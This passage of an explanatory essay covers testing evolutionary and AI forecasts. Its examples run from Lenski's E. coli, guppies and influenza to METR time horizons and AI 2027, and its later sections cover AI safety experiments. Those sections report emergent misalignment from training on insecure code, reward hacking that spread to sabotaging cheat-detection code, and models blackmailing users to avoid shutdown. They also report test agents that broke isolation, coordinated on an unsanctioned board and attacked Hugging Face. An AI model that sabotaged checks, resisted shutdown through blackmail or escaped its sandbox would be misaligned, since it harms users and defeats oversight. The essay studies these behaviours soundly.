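The flasks also contain citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but at about 31,500 generations some bacteria in Ara−3 began to do so. By 33,000 generations their descendants had become much better at it, and the population had grown several-fold, according to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023). None of the other 11 populations has evolved this ability.

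The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if life's history were rewound and run again, it would take a radically different path. Citrate use seemed to fit his view, but it could have been unrepeatable for either of two reasons. It might have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or a fairly ordinary mutation that helped only bacteria with certain earlier changes. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) points out that biologists use "contingency" for both.

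In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from frozen Ara−3 samples of different ages to tell these explanations apart. If the explanation was a rare mutation, bacteria from every age should have had the same small chance of evolving citrate use again. If earlier changes were necessary, only the later samples should have evolved it again.

Citrate use evolved again in 4 of 72 populations in the first experiment, 5 of 340 in the second and 8 of 2,800 in the third. All 17 cases came from samples taken at 20,000 generations or later. In separate tests, the team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations.

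If a third of the restarted populations had come from samples taken before generation 20,000, and the age of the sample made no difference, the chance that all 17 successes would come from later samples would be $(2/3)^{17}$, or about one in 1,000. The real experiments varied in design, and the third experiment was not statistically significant alone, but together they were strong evidence that citrate use depended on earlier changes. Citrate use was still rare, appearing in only about 0.5% of the restarted populations, so both explanations were partly right.

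The size of the populations also makes a single rare mutation a less plausible explanation for citrate use. Lenski (2017) estimated that billions of mutations had occurred in each population by 67,000 generations. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million letters, which allows about 14 million single-letter changes, so a typical one must have occurred dozens of times in every population. The change that first allowed citrate use was a larger rearrangement of DNA, which switched on a gene for a citrate transporter when oxygen was present.

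Later work found that some bacteria in Ara−3 had first adapted to feed on acetate that others released. This seems to have altered their metabolism so that using citrate became slightly beneficial rather than harmful. The first citrate users gained so little that fitter rivals could easily have displaced them. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that the lineage had to keep its potential to adapt until this competition subsided.

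### How rare is citrate use?

In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in media with plenty of citrate and little or no other food, and isolated 46 independent citrate users, some after as few as 12 generations. The mutants needed the same transporter gene as Lenski's. The researchers concluded that citrate use was rare in Lenski's experiment because of the conditions in his flasks.

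This result shows that the mutation isn't extraordinarily hard to produce. But hungry cells in Van Hofwegen's cultures had days or weeks in which even a weak ability to use citrate could help them. Lenski's bacteria got fresh glucose every morning, and cells that grew quickly on glucose kept outcompeting the others. The replay experiments compared old and new samples under the same conditions, so they still show that Ara−3 changed in a way that made citrate use more likely to evolve in Lenski's setup. They can't show how rarely *E. coli* in general evolves this ability.

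Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, say they were responding to Lenski's interpretation and did not claim to refute Gould's theory as a whole. That narrows the dispute to whether the trait rarely evolved because of *E. coli* itself or because of the environment in the experiment. The 2016 result favours the environment as the main reason the trait took so long to evolve.

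### Guppies in Trinidad

Biologists have also run evolution experiments in the wild. In Trinidad's rivers, guppies below waterfalls live with pike cichlids, which often eat adult guppies. Above the waterfalls, the main predator is a killifish that mostly eats small, young guppies. Theory predicts that where adults are likely to die, natural selection favours fish that mature early and put their energy into many small offspring.

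In 1976 John Endler moved about 200 guppies from a dangerous stretch of river to a tributary that had killifish but no guppies or cichlids. After 11 years, or 30 to 60 generations, David Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler found that the descendants matured later and at a larger size, and had fewer but bigger offspring, as the theory predicted. The differences persisted when the researchers raised two generations in identical laboratory tanks, which showed that the differences were inherited and not just a response to the new stream.

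Another prediction failed. The standard theory of ageing implies that animals with many predators should also age faster, because few live long enough to benefit from staying healthy. In 2004 Reznick and colleagues compared guppies from the two kinds of stream in the laboratory. Fish from the dangerous streams did not die sooner or stop breeding earlier, although their swimming declined faster. One possible reason is that guppies in safe streams are more crowded and have less food, so the streams differ in more than the risk of being eaten.

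The guppy experiments also show the danger of extrapolating short-term rates of evolution. In 1997 Reznick's team calculated that introduced guppies had evolved up to ten million times faster than the typical rates in the fossil record. If a population of 2 cm guppies evolved to be 10% longer every 11 years, its descendants would be over 100 metres long after a thousand years. Evolution often reverses or stops once a population has adapted, so the average rate over a long period is far lower than the rate during a burst. The guppies show that natural selection is fast enough to produce the changes in the fossil record, but they don't show how fast it usually is.

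### Forecasting influenza

Forecasting influenza is a test of evolutionary prediction with a deadline. Each February, advisers to the World Health Organization choose the strains for the northern hemisphere's next winter vaccine, because manufacturers need months to produce it. By then, a forecaster has to predict which current variants will be the ancestors of next winter's viruses.

In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model for influenza A/H3N2 that estimated each variant's fitness from its mutations. Mutations that help the virus escape human immunity raised the estimate, and mutations likely to damage its proteins lowered it. On past seasons, the model correctly predicted growth for about 93% of the variants that grew and decline for about 76% of those that declined. The same year, Richard Neher, Colin Russell and Boris Shraiman used only the shape of the viruses' family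 tree, on the principle that a fit virus soon has many branching descendants. Their method made informative predictions in 16 of 19 years.

Neher later helped to show that these results were less impressive than they looked. In 2021 he, Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and other colleagues tested whether mutations that were spreading quickly went on to take over. The best predictor was how common a mutation already was, as biologists would expect if it had no effect on fitness. The family-tree method had still chosen good representatives of future viruses, but mostly because it picked viruses close to the average of the current population. In simulations that followed the standard theory, the methods predicted the future much better, so real influenza seems to lack something the theory assumes.

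One likely reason is that the virus changes its own environment, since more people become immune to a variant as it spreads. Lenski's bacteria, by contrast, get the same amount of glucose every morning, whatever happened the day before.

Influenza forecasters also face a harder question than Wiser's team did, because a vaccine has to match a particular variant. The power law predicts a population's average fitness, but not which mutations will produce it. The vaccine for the winter of 2014–15 was only about 19% effective in the United States, mainly because a new H3N2 variant had spread after the advisers chose the vaccine's strains.

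### What the flasks leave out

A small experiment can support a claim about nature only as far as the small version resembles the large one. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.8 if a claim about nature is true and 0.04 if it is false, provided that the flask works like nature in the relevant way. The likelihood ratio is then 20. If the flask doesn't work like nature, assume the result has a probability of 0.4 whether or not the claim is true. Someone who is 90% sure of the resemblance should use a ratio of

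$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.1 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.76}{0.076} = 10$$

Someone who is only 30% sure that the result holds outside the test setting gets a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Repeating the experiment hardly helps. Even a flawless experiment, which would always give the result if the claim were true and never if it were false, would raise the ratio only to 2.1. This doubt about external validity limits the evidence in the same way as a fault shared by every repetition, and the same limit applies to experiments on AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave.

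Lenski deliberately kept the conditions in his flasks simple. The glucose level is low, partly to discourage the bacteria from living off one another. The bacteria reproduce without sex or gene exchange, and meet no predators, viruses or other species. Nevertheless, in one population two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations, although the team had expected one lineage to take over. This is good evidence that ecological relationships can arise easily, because the conditions made them unlikely.

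Populations that adapt to the flask can also come to depend on it. Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012), in *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, found that three other populations had come to need the citrate for their best growth on glucose, although they could not eat it. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (2020) reports that even the citrate users struggled when citrate was their only food. Some of their populations seemed to lose fitness over 2,500 generations in that medium, and many cells died. High fitness in this experiment is therefore specific to its flask and growth medium.

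Researchers can study the effects of some of these gaps by adding what the experiments lack. In 2016 Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai compared yeast populations with and without sex. Those with sex adapted faster, because sex separated helpful mutations from harmful ones that would otherwise have spread with them. This suggests that a curve measured in asexual bacteria may have the wrong slope for animals. In 2019 Matthew Herron and colleagues reported adding a predator to single-celled algae. Within about 750 generations, two of the five populations had evolved simple multicellular forms that were harder to eat.

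Laboratory experiments can't reproduce evolution over geological time. *E. coli* divides much more slowly in the gut than in the flasks, perhaps a few hundred times a year, so 84,500 generations correspond to only a few centuries in the gut, or about a ten-millionth of the history of life. The experiments support the claims that mutation and selection can keep improving a population for tens of thousands of generations, and that an early change can decide whether a later one is possible. They can't show how often these mechanisms produced the major groups of organisms, or how mass extinctions and drifting continents affected those groups. The evidence for common descent comes from living species and fossils and doesn't depend on these experiments.

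The experiments also can't settle Gould's claim about the whole history of life, because nobody has frozen samples from the Cambrian period. The nearest substitute is to look for similar traits that evolved separately in nature. *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories* (2016) gives the example of *Anolis* lizards, which evolved into a similar range of forms on several Caribbean islands. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues from many such cases, in *Evolution* (2010), that evolution is predictable. But the lizards all descend from similar ancestors, so they resemble Lenski's 12 flasks more than a rerun from the distant past. Biologists can also spot a trait that evolved repeatedly more easily than they can list all the traits that evolved only once, so a long list of repeats doesn't show how common repetition is.

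## Forecasts and hindcasts of AI progress

Researchers can test some forecasts of AI progress on later models, much as Wiser's team tested its fitness curves on later generations of bacteria, because companies have released new models every few months for years and many have been scored on the same benchmarks.

### METR's time horizon

The measure that forecasters cite most often comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark, and pays skilled people to attempt them to see how long they take. It then has an AI model try each task several times, and fits a curve to the results:

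$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when $t=h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. If $b$ is 1, its 80% horizon is a quarter as long.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI models usually finish such tasks much faster. A model's horizon on one kind of work doesn't carry over to other kinds. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the model has to operate a computer by sight.

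### Extending the trend of 2025

In a 2025 paper, METR found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 273 days later, so the trend gives a forecast of

$$60 \times 2^{273/207} \approx 150 \text{ minutes}$$

In its January 2026 table, METR (2026) put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. The trend's forecast was less than half that and fell below the interval. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the trend's forecast was also too low, at 104 minutes against a measured 214 (117 to 480).

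But METR had changed its set of tasks in between. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change cut the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so the new set probably measures something slightly different.

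| Task set | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (minutes) | Forecast for Opus 4.5 | Measured for Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 56 | 140 | 289 (110 to 1,268) |
| New | 60 | 150 | 320 (170 to 729) |

The forecast would have passed the test with the old tasks, because they gave such a wide interval. But both sets of tasks imply that the horizon doubled about every 115 days between these two models, so the change of tasks doesn't explain the faster growth.

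In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours (294 minutes), with an interval of 162 to 624 minutes. The forecast still falls just below it.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the differences between people, however, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR assigned stronger people to the harder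 tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

A better forecast was also possible in February 2025. METR's paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and a forecast with a four-month doubling time would have given about 280 minutes. But that doubling time is easy to choose now that the answer is known. Seismologists would call this whole exercise pseudo-prospective. METR also changed its catalogue of tasks after the forecast period had begun, which the organisers of the California earthquake tests did not do.

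### When the models outgrow the tasks

METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest ones, and Understanding AI reports that the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart. In May 2026 METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

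The unit also has a problem for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, task length made little difference to how hard tasks were for the models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted across the 2-to-30-minute range could overstate how fast the underlying ability was growing.

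METR released a new version of its time horizon chart in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

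### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes explosive during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone. Because the scenario included dated numbers, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland could grade its 2025 predictions in early 2026. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track.

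One of these measures was SWE-bench, a test in which models fix real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025, as a commenter pointed out in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The actual best score was then 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so it had risen at about half the predicted pace.

Another commenter in that thread read the scenario's graph as showing an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the scenario's faster-than-exponential curve. Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months later than predicted, so the scenario would have looked much less accurate in August than it did the following spring.

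The authors' grading deserves some credit because they reported a shortfall and used numbers that anyone can check. But they decided how to turn each miss into a pace of progress, and judged the vaguer predictions themselves. The grades also don't test the scenario's central claim, that AI will speed up AI research enough to cause explosive progress. The 2025 results would have been much the same in a world where benchmarks rise steadily and no explosive progress follows.

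Others have tried to score that central claim, and they disagree. METR staff began examining internal data at Anthropic in August 2026 and reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's index of test results, and that METR, with great uncertainty, attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI) that this puts reality several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

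The technology writer Ramez Naam concludes the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that AI can do real research tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and nine minutes long at Google, both at 80% success. He calculates that the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high.

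Mowshowitz is scoring the speed of progress, while Naam is scoring the length of task that AI completes in messy daily work. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because staff probably hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would keep success rates down even if the models were getting much better. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative.

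### Who was accurate in the near term

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included specialists in those threats and "superforecasters", who had done very well in earlier tournaments on general questions. They forecast outcomes for the next few years and the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 3%.

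In 2025 the institute scored the short-term questions that had been settled. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened.

| Outcome by 2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on academic exam questions (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on reading long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
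| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results aren't independent, because they all came from the same wave of improvement. Multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would favour the specialists by about 65 to one, but the true ratio is probably closer to that of a single question, between two and four to one. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they didn't underestimate the pace of every technology.

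The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk, and found no clear relationship. So an observer can't settle the disagreement about extinction by siding with the forecasters who were more accurate in the first three years. The test was weak, because only a few dozen questions had been resolved and most had nothing to do with AI. Even a strong relationship would have helped only if forecasters who are more accurate over three years are also more accurate over eighty.

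Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and said in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

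Such stories make the pattern look more uniform than it is, because the news covers tests that AI systems beat early but not those that last as long as their designers expected. The tournament is better evidence because its organisers chose the questions in 2022, before the results were known.

### Predicting later models from earlier ones

Researchers can also test a forecasting method by fitting it to older models and checking how well it predicts newer ones that they have held back. Govind Pimpale and colleagues did this in 2025 with 38 language models from a public leaderboard, comparing six methods. Some predicted a model's test score directly from its release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as the rating a model earns when people compare its answers with other models' answers, and then predicted the score from that.

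They then used one of the two-step methods to make a real forecast, that the best AI systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing test, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the best result around that time. The six-point miss is small on the test's scale, but the best system failed about 50% more tasks than forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate progress because it left out gains from letting models reason for longer, but this forecast was too high.

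This forecast and *AI 2027*'s were both too high on the same test, during a period when METR's long-run trend was too low. A test score has to level off as it approaches 100%, but a time horizon has no upper limit. Whether forecasters "underestimated AI" in 2025 therefore depends partly on the measure used.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. As with the hazard maps, a clean record in a small sample is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed estimating the probability $p$ that each test request would produce a harmful answer, even if that probability is one in a million, instead of only checking whether the model gives one. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of requests rises.

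The extrapolation uses the statistics of extremes, which engineers also use for floods. Jones and colleagues transform each probability into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. Among the riskiest requests, the score tends to rise by a constant amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests the tenth riskiest has a probability of 0.0001 of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest has 0.001. The quantity $-\ln p$ is 9.2 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so it shrinks by a quarter for each tenfold step. The method then predicts:

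| Requests | Probability for the riskiest request |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

Someone who repeats the worst of a million requests 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of getting a harmful answer, although a test of 1,000 requests would probably have produced none.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against samples up to 1,000 times larger, for behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals or choosing actions that gain power. In their tests on harmful information, about 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk, but not to certify that a model's risk is just under a limit.

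The method assumes that the test requests come from the same mixture as the real ones. An attacker who searches for weaknesses breaks that assumption, and so would a model that behaves differently when it can detect that it is being tested. The method can forecast how often a known kind of bad answer will appear, but it can't reveal a kind that nobody thought to look for.

### Testing AI forecasters on the past

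It takes years to accumulate settled forecasts, so researchers have tried to get more of them by asking AI models about events that are already over. But the outcome may be in a model's training data, or the model may find it in a search. This problem is called leakage, and climate modellers face a similar one when they test a model against a temperature record they already know.

Researchers usually measure forecast accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The two studies below used different questions, so scores are comparable only within each study.

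| Study | Condition | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) | Search results free of later information | 0.24 |
| | Search results that gave the outcome away | 0.108 |
| *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) | Model knows the outcome and may use it | 0.11 |
| | Model told to ignore what it knows | 0.13 |
| | Model really doesn't know | 0.26 |

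Date filters on search engines let later information through, and telling a model to forget what it knows hardly works. Without later information from search or memory, the models in both studies did about as well as a coin flip.

Partial knowledge of the outcome distorts a forecast's score disproportionately. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as pulling the forecast part of the way towards the truth. Suppose an honest forecast for an event that happened would have been 40%, for a Brier score of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty raises it to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09, removing three-quarters of the measured error.

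The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar check on five leading models, using only questions settled after their training ended, so none could have seen an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by up to 0.061, because they had more information about the world near the end of their training than about later months. The check therefore can't prove that answers leaked or that they didn't.

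The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If someone poses it in 2025 as a question that has already been settled, the answer has to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. The paper reports that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, allowed this kind of deduction.

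In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tried to close the search leak by letting models read only a frozen archive of Reddit posts written before a set date. They tested nine models, all older than the events, on 216 questions from a betting market. Reading the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, with the largest improvement from 0.234 to 0.179. But the forecasts dated from the day before each market closed, and the team used the known outcomes to keep only questions on which the archive held strong evidence. That selection may have removed questions on which people had been confidently wrong, so searching probably helps less in real use.

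### Forecasts that nobody has scored

None of these tests has scored a forecast that AI will cause a catastrophe, or even that it will match people at most work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that forecasters of human-level AI have no settled forecasts to check their calibration against. They recommend treating the forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a date.

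A forecast can fail a consistency test before its outcome is known. In the largest survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines could do every task better than people was 2047, but the median date for automating all jobs was 2116. The survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, so the time businesses take to adopt the technology should not explain the gap, although Sarma and colleagues attribute it to that. Since jobs consist of tasks, most of the 69-year gap reflects how the question was worded, which is a reason to distrust both dates.

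Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues also treat as a stronger signal. Those methods are less independent than they look, because survey respondents and traders follow the same news about the same benchmarks.

Some recent forecasts of catastrophe do have dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who said in a personal capacity that there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. If he meant 10%, six months without such a disaster would favour a sceptic who thought the risk negligible by only about 1.1 to one,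 because the sceptic gave that outcome a probability of nearly 1 and Christiano gave it 0.9. If he repeated the forecast every six months, it would take more than 14 years without a disaster to reject his forecasts at the usual 5% level.

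## Experiments, incidents and converging evidence on AI risk

A forecast that takes 14 years to reject doesn't help anyone who has to decide now, so AI safety researchers also try to produce the failures they fear on a small scale. They deliberately train an AI model, or place it in a staged situation, so that it shows a suspected failure. They call the result a model organism, a term borrowed from biologists' work on fruit flies and bacteria. Like Lenski with his flasks, they can then rerun the process under different conditions.

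### Training on bad code

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. Some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). On a selected set of questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what the model's developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to unrelated questions emergent misalignment.

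Betley's team found the effect by accident, and experts surveyed before publication had not expected it either, so the control experiments were the real tests. The table shows what three hypotheses implied for the model's answers to unrelated questions.

| Hypothesis | Trained on insecure code | Trained on secure code | Trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
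| The model learns only to write bad code | No change | No change | No change |
| Flawed code wears away the model's safety training | Misaligned | No change | Misaligned |
| The model learns to act like someone who means harm | Misaligned | No change | No change |
| Result | Misaligned | No change | No change |

The teaching experiment is the most informative because it kept the assistant's code the same and changed only the user's reason for wanting it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) still describes the effect as an erosion of safety training, and the experiment doesn't quite rule this out, since a safety-trained model would also give flawed code to a teacher who asked for it.

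The harmful-intent hypothesis also has a difficulty, because other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with individually harmless examples, such as aesthetic preferences or answers about excrement. Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test the explanations against each other, because each rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes work by Anna Soligo and colleagues on an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. They compared the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) of misaligned and normal versions and found one direction in which the two differed. Adding that direction to the normal model caused up to 50% of its responses to be misaligned, and removing it from the misaligned model eliminated the misalignment.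 This is strong evidence that the direction causes the misbehaviour, but it doesn't explain why training on bad code strengthens it.

### Learning to cheat

Developers don't normally train models on sabotaged code, but they do use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated scorer rewards success. A model sometimes learns to get the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

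In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested whether learning to cheat has wider effects. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew it could cheat on. If cheating were a narrow skill, nothing else about the model should have changed, but if the model were learning to behave like a rule-breaker in general, it should have started misbehaving in unrelated tests at about the time the cheating spread.

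It did. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting cheats, it sabotaged the code in about 12% of attempts. The rule-breaker hypothesis also implied that cheating should do less damage if the model had permission. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This matches the teaching experiment, in which the user's request also made the bad code acceptable. Two experiments with different training methods therefore suggest that the apparent meaning of an act affects what a model learns from it.

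### How contrived are the experiments?

Critics object that researchers induce the misbehaviour they report. Betley's team filled its training set with sabotaged code, and MacDiarmid's team supplied the cheating instructions. The forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues more generally that people concerned about AI use evidence for one claim to support another, which it calls "evidence mismatch". A commenter replied that laboratory animals and cell cultures don't exactly reproduce human disease either. That is true, but medical researchers have followed thousands of treatments from mice to people and know that many fail along the way. AI researchers have hardly begun to track how well their experimental results hold outside the laboratory.

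Another objection is that researchers measure the effect badly. Most studies ask at most about fifty questions, some fewer than ten, and have another AI model grade the answers. The reported rate of misalignment changes with the questions, the grader and the cut-off, and a model may look misaligned when further training has simply damaged it.

Domingues and colleagues at ETH Zürich designed a test to deal with these problems. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code would not count as misaligned for writing malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment,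 so neither fine-tuning itself nor the wording of the test questions explains the effect.

Domingues and colleagues also found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. In an earlier study, training on insecure code tended to produce control-seeking and privacy violations, whereas training on bad advice produced directly harmful recommendations. Researchers can't identify the cause of misalignment from its overall rate alone, just as they can't identify the cause of warming from the global average temperature alone. Replications that match only the rate may therefore have reproduced different kinds of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the pattern of misbehavior would vary if they repeated the training.

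Replications at least show that the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o or to code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Staged scenarios raise a different doubt, which is that a model may treat them as fiction. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in a simulated office to avoid being shut down. In a 2026 update, it added simulations in which agents (models that act through software over many steps) secretly changed code or helped users commit fraud. It stresses that these are not real-world incidents. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the user in about 55% of the runs where it concluded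 that the situation was real and about 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If that difference holds generally, staged tests may understate misbehaviour. But the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion, so whatever led it to that conclusion could also have affected its behaviour.

### Test agents that reached real systems

The incidents of 2026 are closer to natural observations, because nobody set up the situation to bring out misbehaviour. In July OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into practice programs and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging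 Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model. METR understands that OpenAI had not built that model as a model organism.

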